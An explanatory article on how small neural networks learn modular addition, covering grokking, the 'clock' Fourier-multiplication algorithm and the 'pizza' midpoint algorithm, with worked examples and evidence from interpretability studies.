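# Unexpected algorithms in small trained networks and how they acquired names

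## What is a learned algorithm, and when does it count as alien?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that turns an input into an output. People choose the form of the function and a training procedure, which sets the weights by repeatedly correcting them on examples. After training, the network performs the same operations on every input. Its learned algorithm is those operations written out as steps a person could follow, and nobody designs it in advance. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. Their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, covers mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to recover learned algorithms from the weights.

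No one has yet given a complete account of the algorithms a large network has learned. From 2022 on, some researchers therefore trained networks of a few hundred neurons on exact tasks, such as adding numbers modulo a prime. They found unexpected methods in these networks, now known by names such as the clock, the pizza and group composition via representations. How strange these methods are, and how long they stay strange, depends on the task, the tools for examining a network, and what people mean by "strange".

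### Adding on a clock face

In modular addition, you add two numbers, divide the sum by a fixed number called the modulus, and keep only the remainder. On a twelve-hour clock, six hours after eight o'clock is two o'clock, because 8 + 6 = 14 and 14 divided by 12 leaves 2. This is written 8 + 6 = 2 (mod 12). Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) use this sum to introduce the task in *The Clock and the Pizza*. For a modulus p, the inputs run from 0 to p − 1, so a table of p rows and p columns covers the whole task. Researchers usually pick a prime. Zhong and colleagues used 59, while Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) used 113 in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, which gives a table of 12,769 entries.

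In the set-up of Nanda and colleagues, the network receives the number 8 as a list of 113 entries, all zero except for a 1 in the place that belongs to 8. Any two such lists differ in the same way, so nothing in the input shows that 9 comes after 8 or that 8 is larger than 6. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), who introduced this kind of experiment in *Grokking*, describe the inputs as "discrete symbols with no internal structure". They point out that, for a prime p, multiplying the non-zero numbers modulo p is the same task as adding modulo p − 1, apart from the labels. A network that is given only which symbols go together therefore cannot distinguish the two tasks. Modulo 5, for instance, the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 3 are 2 to the power 0, 1, 2 and 3. Multiplying 4 by 3 gives 12, which is 2 modulo 5. Adding their exponents, 2 and 3, gives 5, which is 1 modulo 4, and 2 to the power 1 is also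 2.

The input to Nanda and colleagues' network has three positions, one for each number and one for an equals sign. The first layer replaces each symbol with its embedding, a list of 128 numbers that training sets separately for every symbol. Four attention heads then move information between positions. At the equals sign, each head computes how much weight to give each number, mixes transformed copies of the two embeddings in those proportions, and adds the mixture to what is already there. Because the weights depend on the inputs, attention can in effect multiply something derived from one number by something derived from the other, which simply adding embeddings cannot do.

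The next layer has 512 ReLU (rectified linear unit) neurons. Each computes a weighted sum of its 128 inputs, called its pre-activation, and outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The last layers turn the 512 outputs into 113 logits, one score for each possible answer, and the network's answer is the one with the highest score. A network for the twelve-hour clock would have twelve logits, and it would get 8 + 6 right if the logit for 2 were the highest. Some networks in this literature lack working attention. For example, Zhong and colleagues also trained a version with constant attention weights, which amounts to a ReLU layer alone.

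The embeddings, attention weights, neuron weights and output weights all start out random, and training adjusts them together. At each step the training program computes the loss, a single number that is large when the right answers get low scores, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. Many researchers add weight decay, which also shrinks all weights a little at each step, so a weight stays large only if it lowers the loss enough to offset the shrinking. Nanda and colleagues trained on 30% of the table, about 3,800 pairs, for 40,000 passes and kept the remaining pairs for testing. A network of this size can fit the training pairs either by storing them one by one or by computing the rule, but only computing the rule also gives the right answers for the rest of the table.

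Grokking is a late jump from fitting only the training data to fitting unseen data as well. Power and colleagues trained a small transformer, a type of network built around attention, on half of the table for division modulo 97. It answered nearly all the training pairs correctly within 1,000 steps. On the other half, it barely beat guessing until about step 100,000 and became nearly perfect only close to step 1,000,000. They ran this experiment without weight decay to show how late the jump can come. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory text, defines the grokking delay as the ratio of the two times, which here is a thousand or more. The jump drew researchers to modular arithmetic because something must have changed inside the network while its training score stayed flat. The table is also finite, so an experimenter can check every held-out input exactly, as *Dissecting Geometric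 Constraints in Grokking* (2026) notes. The delay is not a fixed property of arithmetic, however. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it on images, language and molecules and removed it on arithmetic-like data. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) reports that restricting an architecture to match the symmetries of modular addition can greatly shorten the delay or eliminate it.

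### Reading an algorithm off the weights

Two networks can fill in the whole table correctly using different steps, so their answers don't show which algorithm each one uses. To find out, researchers reverse-engineer the networks. This approach owes much to Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), who argued in *Zoom In*, an essay on image-recognition networks, that one can read meaningful algorithms directly off the weights. They gave the name "circuit" to the unit they studied, the part of a network's weights that carries out one identifiable computation.

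To work out what algorithm a small arithmetic network has learned, a researcher plots a neuron's output for every pair of inputs, or decomposes a weight matrix, and looks for regular patterns. The researcher uses these patterns to guess a formula for what that part of the network computes, then tests whether the formula is correct.

One test of a proposed formula is the fraction of variance it explains. Suppose a neuron outputs 1, 3, 5 and 7 on four inputs, and the formula predicts 2, 3, 5 and 6. The average output is 4, and the squared distances from it sum to 9 + 1 + 1 + 9 = 20. The formula's squared errors sum to 1 + 0 + 0 + 1 = 2, so it explains 1 − 2/20 = 90% of the variance. A good explanation needs a high figure, but a wrong formula can also reach a fairly high one. When Zhong and colleagues fitted two rival formulas to the logits of one simplified network, the formula they rejected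 still explained about 75% of the variance, against 99% for the other.

The other main test is ablation, or removing a component, usually by setting its values to zero, and measuring the effect on performance. If the formula includes the right parts, removing them should severely reduce the network's performance, and removing everything else should leave it intact. Nanda and colleagues got this result with their addition network, where removing the parts they had classed as noise under their formula even slightly improved the loss. Olah and colleagues add a harder test, in which the researcher sets a circuit's weights by hand to match the proposed explanation and checks whether it behaves like the original.

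### Waves as coordinates

Much of what researchers found in these networks is easy to see only after the raw numbers are rewritten as waves. For example, suppose each of the twelve marks on a clock face has a height. If the heights rise and fall once on the way round, they trace a wave of frequency 1, and if they rise and fall three times, a wave of frequency 3. A cosine wave of frequency k has the height cos(2πkx/p) at position x, where p is the number of positions (12 on the clock). The sine wave has the same shape, shifted by a quarter of a cycle.

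The cosine and sine together place x on a circle, with the cosine as its horizontal position and the sine as its vertical one. With modulus 12, frequency 1 places the numbers 0 to 11 around the circle like the hours on a clock. At frequency 5, each number lands five hours after the previous one, so 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 land on the marks 0, 5, 10, 3 and 8, and each of the twelve numbers gets its own mark. But frequency 4 puts 0, 3, 6 and 9 on the same mark. With a prime modulus p, every frequency from 1 to p − 1 gives each number its own point.

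The Fourier transform rewrites any list of p numbers as a sum of such waves. For example, the heights 1, 0, −1, 0 repeated three times round the clock take twelve numbers to state mark by mark, but only one in waves, because the list is a cosine of frequency 3 with height 1. The original list can be recovered exactly from the waves. The transform is a change of coordinates, like giving a church's position on a map using rotated axes instead of north and east. For a modulus of 113, the new coordinates are one constant, 56 cosines and 56 sines, which is still 113 in total. For a quantity that depends on two inputs, such as a neuron's output for each pair, they are products of a wave in one input and a wave in the other.

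Any list of numbers can be written as a sum of waves, even a random one, so writing a network's weights this way doesn't show that they are periodic. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, the online write-up that preceded the paper by Nanda and colleagues, describes the transform as "just a change of basis". The evidence for periodic structure is how few waves the network needs, since random numbers would spread over all 113 coordinates. When a handful of frequencies account for nearly all of the weights, training has given the weights a periodic structure, and those frequencies are called the network's key frequencies.

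### Would another network learn the same thing?

A formula that fits one network may be useless for the next. Universality is the hypothesis that similar networks trained on similar data form similar circuits. Olah and colleagues proposed it as a speculative claim and admitted that their evidence was anecdotal. To show why it matters, they pointed out that it would make little sense to study cells in general if every species had cells with completely different organelles. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) argue in *A Toy Model of Universality* that if the hypothesis holds, what researchers learn from small networks carries over to the large models that people use, and that if it fails, effort should shift to automated tools that can work on the large models directly.

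They also split the universality hypothesis into two versions. Strong universality is the claim that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Weak universality is the claim that models share only underlying principles, which each implements in somewhat arbitrary circuits. Their own experiments supported the weak version. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, also favours it, but bases this conclusion on the same study.

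Whether two networks have learned the same algorithm depends largely on what one compares. Two networks may both place the numbers on circles but use different frequencies, so that their formulas match but their weights differ. Trott's *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* offers other criteria for language models, such as whether two circuits sit at similar depths or have a similar internal arrangement of attention heads. No criterion is correct for every purpose, and a claim that networks "converge" means little without a stated criterion.

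### What "alien" can mean

People call a learned algorithm alien for at least three reasons, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the others.

Sometimes people call a learned algorithm alien when they mean that nobody predicted it. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* describes its work on modular addition as having extracted "non-trivial and unexpected algorithms" from a trained network. Olah and colleagues found neurons in an image network that respond to coarse patterns on one side of their field of view and fine patterns on the other. They had not anticipated these neurons and at first found them confusing, but later judged them simple and elegant, a natural cue for the edge of an object against a blurred background. Surprise of this kind depends on what particular people expected at a particular time, which is difficult to check because hardly anyone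 writes predictions down beforehand. The modular addition result was not a complete surprise. Power and colleagues had already plotted their networks' output weights and seen the numbers arranged in a circle, though they did not explain how a network might compute with one.

Calling a learned algorithm alien may instead mean that nobody had described it before. Chughtai and colleagues write of their algorithm for combining elements of groups that they are "not aware of this algorithm existing in any prior literature". This is a claim about the written record, so one older publication would refute it, and the method stops being undescribed once a paper on it is published. The claim can be true of a method whose ingredients are all old, and theirs draws on representation theory, an established branch of pure mathematics.

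A much stronger claim is that people could not understand the method even after analysis, because it cannot be stated in terms they can follow. Zhong and colleagues make only the weaker claims about their pizza algorithm, which they call "previously undescribed, less intuitive, but comprehensible". A method would be lastingly alien only if people still could not understand it after competent analysis, so the pizza algorithm is unfamiliar but not lastingly alien.

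Failure to explain a network does not show that its algorithm is alien, since the tools may be poor or the time too short. Olah and colleagues describe an image neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, which share no feature that they could find. If a neuron with five unrelated meanings feeds another with five, there are in effect 25 connections, which are hard to analyse separately. They regard such neurons as a major obstacle, yet they could still list what activates the neuron, and they hoped to find ways of separating the meanings. A successful explanation is easier to demonstrate, but it is seldom complete. A formula that explains 95% of the variance leaves 5% unexplained, and anyone who then calls the network understood is assuming that the remainder is noise. Ablation can test that assumption, at least for the behaviour that the experimenter measures.

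Small arithmetic networks are about the most favourable cases for such success. The same self-review acknowledges that a small model on a clean task made interpretability unusually easy. The mathematics of the task was also worked out long before anyone trained a network on it, so an analyst who finds a circle has theorems ready to apply. It would therefore be striking to find an algorithm here that stayed alien. Failing to find one would be weaker evidence about networks whose tasks have no such mathematics.

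## How does a network add numbers with Fourier components?

Neel Nanda found the first of these methods in 2022 by reading the weights of a small transformer that adds modulo 113. He was doing independent research after leaving the AI company Anthropic, where he had worked on interpretability. His collaborator Tom Lieberum had already built a minimal version of the grokking experiment and noticed that the network's internal values vary periodically with the inputs. Nanda worked out how the network used them. He described the method in a forum post in August 2022 and in a January 2023 paper with Lawrence Chan, Lieberum, Jess Smith and Jacob Steinhardt. Chan's work included checking whether the method also appeared in other networks.

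Nanda wrote in the post that he "did not predict or understand this algorithm in advance", and he had done nothing to steer the training towards it. In a February 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, he recalled staring at the weights for a week and a half before he saw what the network was doing, then refining his account for another week or two. The network was applying school trigonometry to points on a circle.

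### From two numbers to a score for each answer

For a modulus p and a frequency k, the method represents each number a as a rotation by a steps, where each step is k/p of a full circle. Rotating by a steps and then by b steps is the same as rotating by a + b steps. Since p steps make exactly k full circles and return to the starting point, a sum of p or more ends at the same point as its remainder modulo p. The method therefore needs no separate step to take the remainder.

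One step has size w = 2πk/p radians. The network stores the cosine and sine of the angle wa instead of the angle itself, and computes with them in four stages.

First, the embedding supplies cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb). The embedding is a table with one row for each symbol, so the network does not have to learn trigonometric functions in general. With a modulus of 113, it has to store 113 cosines and 113 sines for each frequency, and any other values would be just as easy to store.

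Second, the attention heads and the neurons combine the four values into the cosine and sine of the sum, using the angle-addition identities:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Nanda and colleagues' first description of the algorithm has a misprint in the first identity, which reads cos(wa) cos(wa) instead of cos(wa) cos(wb), but they print it correctly later. Multiplying these values is the hard step for a network, because one depends on a and the other depends on b. Researchers took longer to explain how the neurons do it.

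Third, the output weights give every candidate answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

This step is an ordinary weighted sum, because cos(wc) and sin(wc) don't depend on the inputs and can be stored as fixed output weights. Geometrically, it turns the point for a + b back by c steps and takes the horizontal coordinate. If c is the right answer, the turns cancel and the score is 1, the largest value a cosine can take. With a prime modulus, every other candidate scores less than 1.

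Fourth, the network does all this at several frequencies at once and adds up the scores.

### Five plus four, modulo seven

Modulo 7, 5 + 4 = 2, because 9 divided by 7 leaves a remainder of 2. At frequency 1, each step is a seventh of a circle, about 51.4 degrees. The number 5 is then the point (cosine, sine) = (−0.223, −0.975), and 4 is (−0.901, −0.434).

The first identity gives the cosine of the sum as (−0.223)(−0.901) − (−0.975)(−0.434) = 0.200 − 0.423 = −0.223. The second gives the sine as (−0.975)(−0.901) + (−0.223)(−0.434) = 0.878 + 0.097 = 0.975. The point (−0.223, 0.975) lies 102.9 degrees around the circle, which is two steps, so the calculation gives 2 without computing 9 first.

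Candidate 3 has the point (−0.901, 0.434), so the third identity gives it a score of (−0.223)(−0.901) + (0.975)(0.434) = 0.623. Candidate 2 has the same coordinates as the sum, so it scores 1. The table gives the scores of all seven candidates at frequency 1, at frequency 2, and for the two together.

| Candidate answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
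| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

Frequency 1 alone picks the right answer, 2, but 1 and 3 score fairly close to it because they sit next to 2 on the circle. Frequency 2 takes double steps around the circle, which moves 1 and 3 further from 2 and brings 5 and 6 nearer. Because the closest wrong answers differ between the two frequencies, adding them raises the right answer's score to 2 but leaves the highest wrong scores at 0.40, so the lead grows from 0.38 to 1.60. Adding frequency 3, the only other distinct frequency for this modulus, would bring all six wrong answers to −0.5 and the right answer to 3.

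With a modulus of 113, a single frequency does much worse. At frequency 14, eight steps cover 8 × 14 = 112 marks out of 113, almost a whole number of turns, so an answer wrong by 8 scores 0.998. Frequency 35 gives the same answer −0.990, which rules it out. An answer wrong by 16 is harder to rule out because it scores 0.994 at frequency 14 and 0.961 at frequency 35. A third frequency, 52, gives it about −0.65 (the paper prints −0.56). When the scores from all five frequencies used by the network of Nanda and colleagues are added with equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and the closest rival about 2.6.

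The size of the lead matters because the loss depends on probabilities computed from the logits. A wrong answer whose logit is 16 lower than the right answer's is about nine million times less likely. To get a lead of 16 from frequency 14 alone, whose lead is only 0.0015, the network would have to multiply its scores by more than 10,000. With all five frequencies, it has to multiply them by less than seven. Large multipliers need large weights, which weight decay shrinks.

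### Evidence from the network for modulus 113

Nanda and colleagues first applied the Fourier transform to the embedding. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had any appreciable size, and only five of those mattered later in the network: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The logits, as functions of the two inputs a and b, had twenty sizeable components. These were the four products of a sine or cosine in a and a sine or cosine in b at each of the five key frequencies.

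The algorithm predicts sparse waves, but finding them doesn't show that a network uses it. Zhong and colleagues later described a different method, the pizza algorithm, that starts from the same kind of circles. The evidence about the addition step comes from the other end of the network.

Ten patterns, a cosine and a sine in c for each key frequency, reproduce the matrix of output weights with a remainder under 0.55% of its size. Each pattern has a matching weighted sum of the 512 neuron outputs. If the network uses the algorithm, the sum for the cosine pattern at frequency 14 should be a multiple of cos(w(a + b)), so the coefficients of cos(wa)cos(wb) and sin(wa)sin(wb) should have equal size and opposite sign.

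The measured coefficients were 44.6 and −43.6. A single wave in a + b explained 93.2% of the variance of that sum, and 93.5% to 98.2% for the other nine. There is no reason to expect coefficients of nearly equal size in an arbitrary periodic function of a and b, so this agreement is better evidence for the angle-addition step than the waves in the embedding are.

Next they fitted the logits themselves. There is one logit for each pair of inputs and each candidate answer, about 1.44 million in total. A sum of five cosines of the form cos(w(a + b − c)), with one adjustable coefficient for each frequency, explained 95% of the logits' variance. Replacing the real logits with this formula lowered the test loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, which roughly means that the chance of a wrong answer fell from one in four million to one in twenty-one million. They had fitted the five coefficients to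 all the pairs, including the test pairs, but five numbers cannot store the answers to almost 9,000 unseen sums. The 5% of the variance that the formula leaves out therefore slightly harms the network's performance on this task.

They also altered the network from the inside, in several ways.

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace 433 neurons with single-frequency formulas | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ |
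| Keep only the parts of those formulas that are waves in a + b | 5.54 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten predicted directions in the neuron outputs | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove those ten directions and keep the rest | 5.27 |

Without the ten directions, the network does worse than guessing at random among the 113 answers, which gives a loss of 4.73. Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the logits also raised the loss considerably, while removing any one of the other 51 did not raise it.

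The table counts the 433 neurons for which a single key frequency explains over 85% of the variance in output. For example, 44 of them belong to frequency 14, and their connections to the logits contain almost only the cosine and sine of that frequency. The network thus runs five nearly separate copies of the same calculation, one for each frequency, and adds the results at the end. The other 79 of the 512 neurons fit less well, and the test left them unchanged.

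These experiments establish what the neurons pass to the output, but they are less informative about how the neurons compute it, because there is more than one way to compute the cos(w(a + b)) that a direction carries.

### The same method with other frequencies

A result from one network could be a fluke, so Nanda and colleagues trained four more with the same design and different random starting weights. All four passed the same tests. Removing their key frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, while removing everything else lowered it from about 2 × 10⁻⁷ to about 6 × 10⁻⁸. But each network used a different set of frequencies: 2, 9, 19 and 31 in the first; 40, 44 and 53 in the second; 31, 45, 49 and 52 in the third; and 17, 32, 42 and 51 in the fourth. Nanda told AXRP that the choice is "basically arbitrary".

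Further runs varied the modulus (53 and 109 as well as 113), the number of layers and the share of the table used for training. The paper concludes that every network that was trained with weight decay and generalised had learned some variant of the algorithm. In 20 of these 21 networks, the sum of cosines explained between 84% and 99% of the variance of the logits.

The remaining network was trained on 80% of the table and used only two frequencies, and the formula explained just 63.9%. Zhong and colleagues got a better fit from the formula they rejected for a different network. The argument for counting this network's algorithm as the same one is based on its neuron outputs, where waves in a + b explained 94% on average.

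Replacing weight decay with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons during training, gave messier results. At the lowest dropout rate, the networks used eight or nine frequencies, the formula explained 71% to 74%, and accuracy stopped at about 99.6%. The paper suggests that these networks may not have trained for long enough and that dropout may force a network to keep spare copies of everything.

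Zhong and colleagues independently tested this account on a standard one-layer transformer with a modulus of 59. They reduced its embedding to its six largest directions, which form three circles, and it still answered every sum correctly. When they kept one circle at a time, the logits for correct answers varied with a + b, which the formula does not predict. For a correct answer, a + b − c is zero and every cosine equals 1, so all correct answers should get the same logit. They guess that the network adds the angles almost perfectly but that the last step, converting the angle to a logit, is imprecise.

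### An unexpected method made of ordinary parts

The algorithm combines the angle-addition identities from trigonometry with the usual picture of modular arithmetic, in which the numbers modulo p are placed around a circle. Both are standard, but Nanda had not expected training to put them together. A person usually adds the two numbers and subtracts p if the result is p or more, but the network never represents the ordinary sum.

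In hindsight the method suits a transformer well, because transformers mostly compute weighted sums and the algorithm uses only those and one round of multiplication. On AXRP, Nanda called the work "emphatically not obvious in foresight", but said that it now seemed to him "obviously" how a neural network would do the task. The algorithm also explains the circle that Power and colleagues had seen when they plotted output weights. The weights for each candidate c contain cos(wc) and sin(wc), which form a circle when plotted against each other.

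Nanda also said in the same interview that a researcher at DeepMind had come up with the algorithm independently, which he took as a sign that it didn't depend on one person's lucky inspiration. His forum post had called the algorithm new, but a footnote narrowed this to new to him, because a friend had also worked it out while exploring grokking. The claim that he didn't foresee the method therefore rests on his own account, and the claim that nobody else had thought of it is much weaker.

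The January 2023 paper called the method "Fourier multiplication" because the network writes the inputs as Fourier components and multiplies them. Later that year, Zhong and colleagues renamed it the "Clock" algorithm. They introduced it with the example of a meeting that starts at 10 and lasts 3 hours. On a clock face, adding the angles for 10 and 3 gives the end time, 1.

The newer name, "Clock," describes the algorithm's geometry but not its arithmetic. A wall clock has modulus 12 and frequency 1, and its hand adds hours by moving. The network instead calculates the new position by multiplying coordinates. It also uses several clocks at once, one for each key frequency.

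Zhong and colleagues needed a short name for the clock algorithm because they were contrasting it with the pizza algorithm. Later researchers challenged that distinction. In their abstract, written the year after Nanda's post, Zhong and colleagues already call the clock algorithm "familiar".

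## How does the pizza algorithm differ from the clock?

Both algorithms perform modular addition, but the clock algorithm adds two angles, while the pizza algorithm averages two points on a circle. Zhong and colleagues, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found and named the pizza algorithm after they slightly changed a network's design and trained it on modular addition. They presented it in 2023 at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, as a counter-example to several studies suggesting that networks trained on a well-understood task reliably rediscover known algorithms for it.

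The paper centres on two networks that add modulo 59. Both have embeddings of 128 numbers, four attention heads and 512 ReLU neurons, and both trained for 20,000 passes on 80% of the 3,481 pairs. Model B has ordinary attention, like the network of Nanda and colleagues, and it learned the clock. Model A has constant attention, which means that every head gives both numbers the same fixed weight, whatever the numbers are. It learned the pizza. (The sentence that opens the paper's fourth section has the two models the wrong way round.)

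Constant attention cannot compute the products that the clock needs, such as cos(wa) cos(wb). With fixed weights, it can only add transformed copies of the two embeddings, so the neurons receive something close to a plain sum.

### One line for each answer

The pizza algorithm starts from the same circles as the clock, with a at the point (cos(wa), sin(wa)) and b at (cos(wb), sin(wb)), where w is again the angle of one step. The network then takes the point halfway between them:

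midpoint = ½ (cos(wa) + cos(wb), sin(wa) + sin(wb))

The school identities for adding two cosines or two sines turn this into

midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The bracket is a point on the circle at half the sum's angle. The factor in front is a number between −1 and 1 that moves this point towards the centre or through it to the other side. So the sum of a and b fixes a line through the centre, and their difference fixes where on that line the midpoint falls.

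The twelve-hour clock shows why this works. Counting 12 as 0, the pairs 2 and 3, 1 and 4, and 12 and 5 all add up to 5, and their midpoints lie in the direction halfway between the 2 and the 3. The pairs 11 and 6, 10 and 7, and 9 and 8 also give 5 after taking the remainder, and their midpoints lie in the opposite direction, between the 8 and the 9, so all six midpoints are on one line through the centre. In general, adding the modulus to the sum turns the half-angle by a whole number of half-turns, which maps a line through the centre onto itself. The remainder therefore needs no separate step, as in the clock algorithm.

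Each possible answer has its own line through the centre of the disc. The points closer to that line than to any other form two thin slices on opposite sides of the centre, so a modulus of p divides the disc into 2p slices. The network adds two numbers by finding the slice that contains their midpoint.

### Absolute values in place of products

A network has to turn the midpoint into a score for each answer. The networks that Zhong and colleagues examined do this by doubling the midpoint's angle, which brings the two ends of each answer's line together. On the clock face, the direction 2.5 doubles to 5, and the direction 8.5 doubles to 17, which is also 5. A network could instead measure how far the midpoint reaches along each answer's line and ignore the direction, but Zhong and colleagues say trained networks rarely do this.

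The doubling relies on an approximation:

|cos(t)| − |sin(t)| ≈ cos(2t)

The two sides agree exactly at every multiple of 45 degrees and never differ by more than about 0.17. Suppose the midpoint has horizontal coordinate x and vertical coordinate y. Then |x| − |y| is roughly the cosine of the full angle w(a + b), multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the centre. Doing the same with axes turned by 45 degrees, which means computing (|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2, gives the sine, multiplied by the same distance. The output weights then combine these two values with cos(wc) and sin(wc), as they do in the clock, and the score for answer c is approximately

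|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The clock's score is the second factor alone.

Two ReLU neurons can compute |x| if one receives x, the other receives −x, and their outputs are added. Since x and y come from adding the two embeddings, the network never has to multiply a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b. Trained networks use more than the four absolute values in this recipe. In one small network whose weights Zhong and colleagues examined in full, 44 neurons work on a single circle, and their combined output closely approximates the cosine of the doubled angle.

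The extra factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)| comes from adding the embeddings. The paper proves that any weighted sum of cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb) that treats the two numbers alike contains the factor cos(w(a − b)/2). A neuron that receives only the sum of the embeddings therefore gets a weaker signal as the two points move apart. The paper therefore identifies a pizza by the factor in the logits and leaves open which neurons produce it.

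### Five plus four, and six plus three

For 5 + 4 = 2 modulo 7, the sum worked through for the clock, the midpoint at frequency 1 is (−0.562, −0.704). It lies 0.90 from the centre at an angle of 231.4 degrees. Doubling the angle gives 462.9 degrees, or 102.9 after subtracting a full turn, which is the angle for 2.

The absolute values only approximate this result, putting the doubled point at (−0.143, 0.794) instead of its exact position, (−0.200, 0.878). The approximation still picks the right answer, since candidate 2 scores 0.81 and the next-highest candidate scores 0.53.

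The sum 6 + 3 is also 2 modulo 7, but 6 and 3 lie almost opposite each other on the circle, and their midpoint is (−0.139, −0.174). This point lies in the same direction as the midpoint of 5 and 4 but is only 0.22 from the centre. The right answer therefore scores 0.22, and the closest wrong answers score 0.14. The clock would give the right answer a score of 1 for both sums.

At frequency 2, the numbers 6 and 3 are close together, and 5 and 4 are further apart. The table shows the score the pizza formula gives the right answer for each kind of pair that adds up to 2.

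| Sum | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 5 + 4 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 1.52 |
| 2 + 0 | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 6 + 3 | 0.22 | 0.90 | 1.12 |

With both circles, the right answer's lead for 6 + 3 grows from 0.08 to 0.76. The lead for 2 + 0 grows less, because its numbers are fairly far apart on both circles. If frequency 3 were added, the right answer would get the same score, 1.75, for every pair of different numbers.

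### Opposite points and accompanying pizzas

With an even modulus, a single pizza fails completely on some pairs. On a twelve-hour clock, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, as are 2 and 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so the midpoint can't distinguish a sum of 8 from a sum of 10. An odd modulus such as 59 has no exact opposites, but for the worst pairs the factor falls to 0.027.

Model A uses three main circles, at frequencies 17, 3 and 44. Two numbers that differ by 26 are almost opposite on the circle at frequency 17, where their factor is 0.03. Their factors at frequencies 3 and 44 are 0.53 and 0.34, so the network can still get the right answer from those circles.

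To see what each circle contributes, Zhong and colleagues deleted everything in the embedding except the two directions that hold one circle, a step they call circle isolation. With one circle left, Model A got only 32.8% of the sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between a and b, as the pizza formula predicts. With all three main circles, the paper reports an accuracy of 91.4% in the main text but 99.7% in a footnote and an appendix. Model B's accuracy with one circle left did not depend on the difference between a and b.

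Each of Model A's main circles also has a partner at twice the frequency, which the paper calls an accompanying pizza. Doubling the frequency doubles the angle between two numbers, so points 180 degrees apart on the main circle are 360 degrees apart on the partner, which means that they coincide. The partner's midpoint is therefore far from the centre for exactly the pairs that the main circle handles badly. It needs no angle-doubling either, because half of a doubled angle is already w(a + b). The partner's score for answer c is

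−cos(w(a − b)) × cos(w(a + b − c))

This formula explains between 97.2% and 97.7% of the variance of the logits when only a partner circle remains. It has no absolute value, so it can have the wrong sign. In the example modulo 7, the partner of the frequency-1 circle gives the right answer a value of 0.90 for 6 + 3 but −0.62 for 5 + 4. A partner circle can help only if the main circles outweigh it on pairs that lie close together.

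The partner circles hardly matter in the finished Model A. Deleting them lowers accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points, and accuracy is 16.7% with the partners alone, compared with 100% with all six circles. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the partners form early to cover the nearly opposite pairs and that weight decay later shrinks their influence. An observation from earlier in training supports this. Deleting a similar partner circle from a constant-attention network after 600 passes cut accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%.

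### Telling the two methods apart

The most direct evidence that Model A uses the pizza algorithm comes from its logits. Zhong and colleagues isolated each of Model A's main circles and compared both formulas with all 205,379 logits, one for each combination of a, b and c. The pizza formula explained 99.2% to 99.3% of the variance, and the clock formula explained 75.4% to 75.6%. The clock formula's share is high because the two formulas differ only by a factor that averages 0.64, so the clock formula would explain about 80% of the variance even in a network that followed the pizza formula exactly.

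Fitting formulas circle by circle is slow, so the paper also introduces two metrics that a program can compute for any network. One of them, gradient symmetricity, compares how small changes to the two embeddings affect a logit. The gradient of a logit with respect to an embedding lists how fast the logit changes as each of the embedding's 128 numbers changes. Gradient symmetricity is the cosine of the angle between the gradients for the embeddings of a and b, averaged over 100 random combinations of a, b and c. The pizza algorithm uses only the sum of the embeddings, so a small change to either one has the same effect. In the clock, the effect of changing one embedding depends on the other, and the two gradients generally differ. Gradient symmetricity is 99.37% for Model A and 33.36% for Model B.

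Model A's high gradient symmetry is partly a result of its design. If attention passes on little more than the sum of the two embeddings, the gradients will be nearly symmetric whatever the neurons do afterwards. A high value is therefore good evidence against the clock but weak evidence for the pizza, and the paper uses the metric to rule out the clock.

Zhong and colleagues treat distance irrelevance as the decisive sign of a pizza. It measures how little the right answer's score, or logit, depends on the difference between a and b. You take the standard deviation of the right answers' logits for each difference, average these, and divide by the standard deviation of all the right answers' logits together. The result is 0 if the difference alone determines the logit, as in a perfect pizza, and close to 1 if the difference has no influence. Model A scores 0.17 and Model B 0.85. Zhong and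 colleagues give 0 to 0.4 as the typical range for pizzas and 0.4 to 1 for clocks.

A perfect clock would give every correct answer the same logit, so the metric would be zero divided by zero. Model B's high value therefore reflects the imperfection already seen in its logits, which vary with a + b and hardly at all with a − b.

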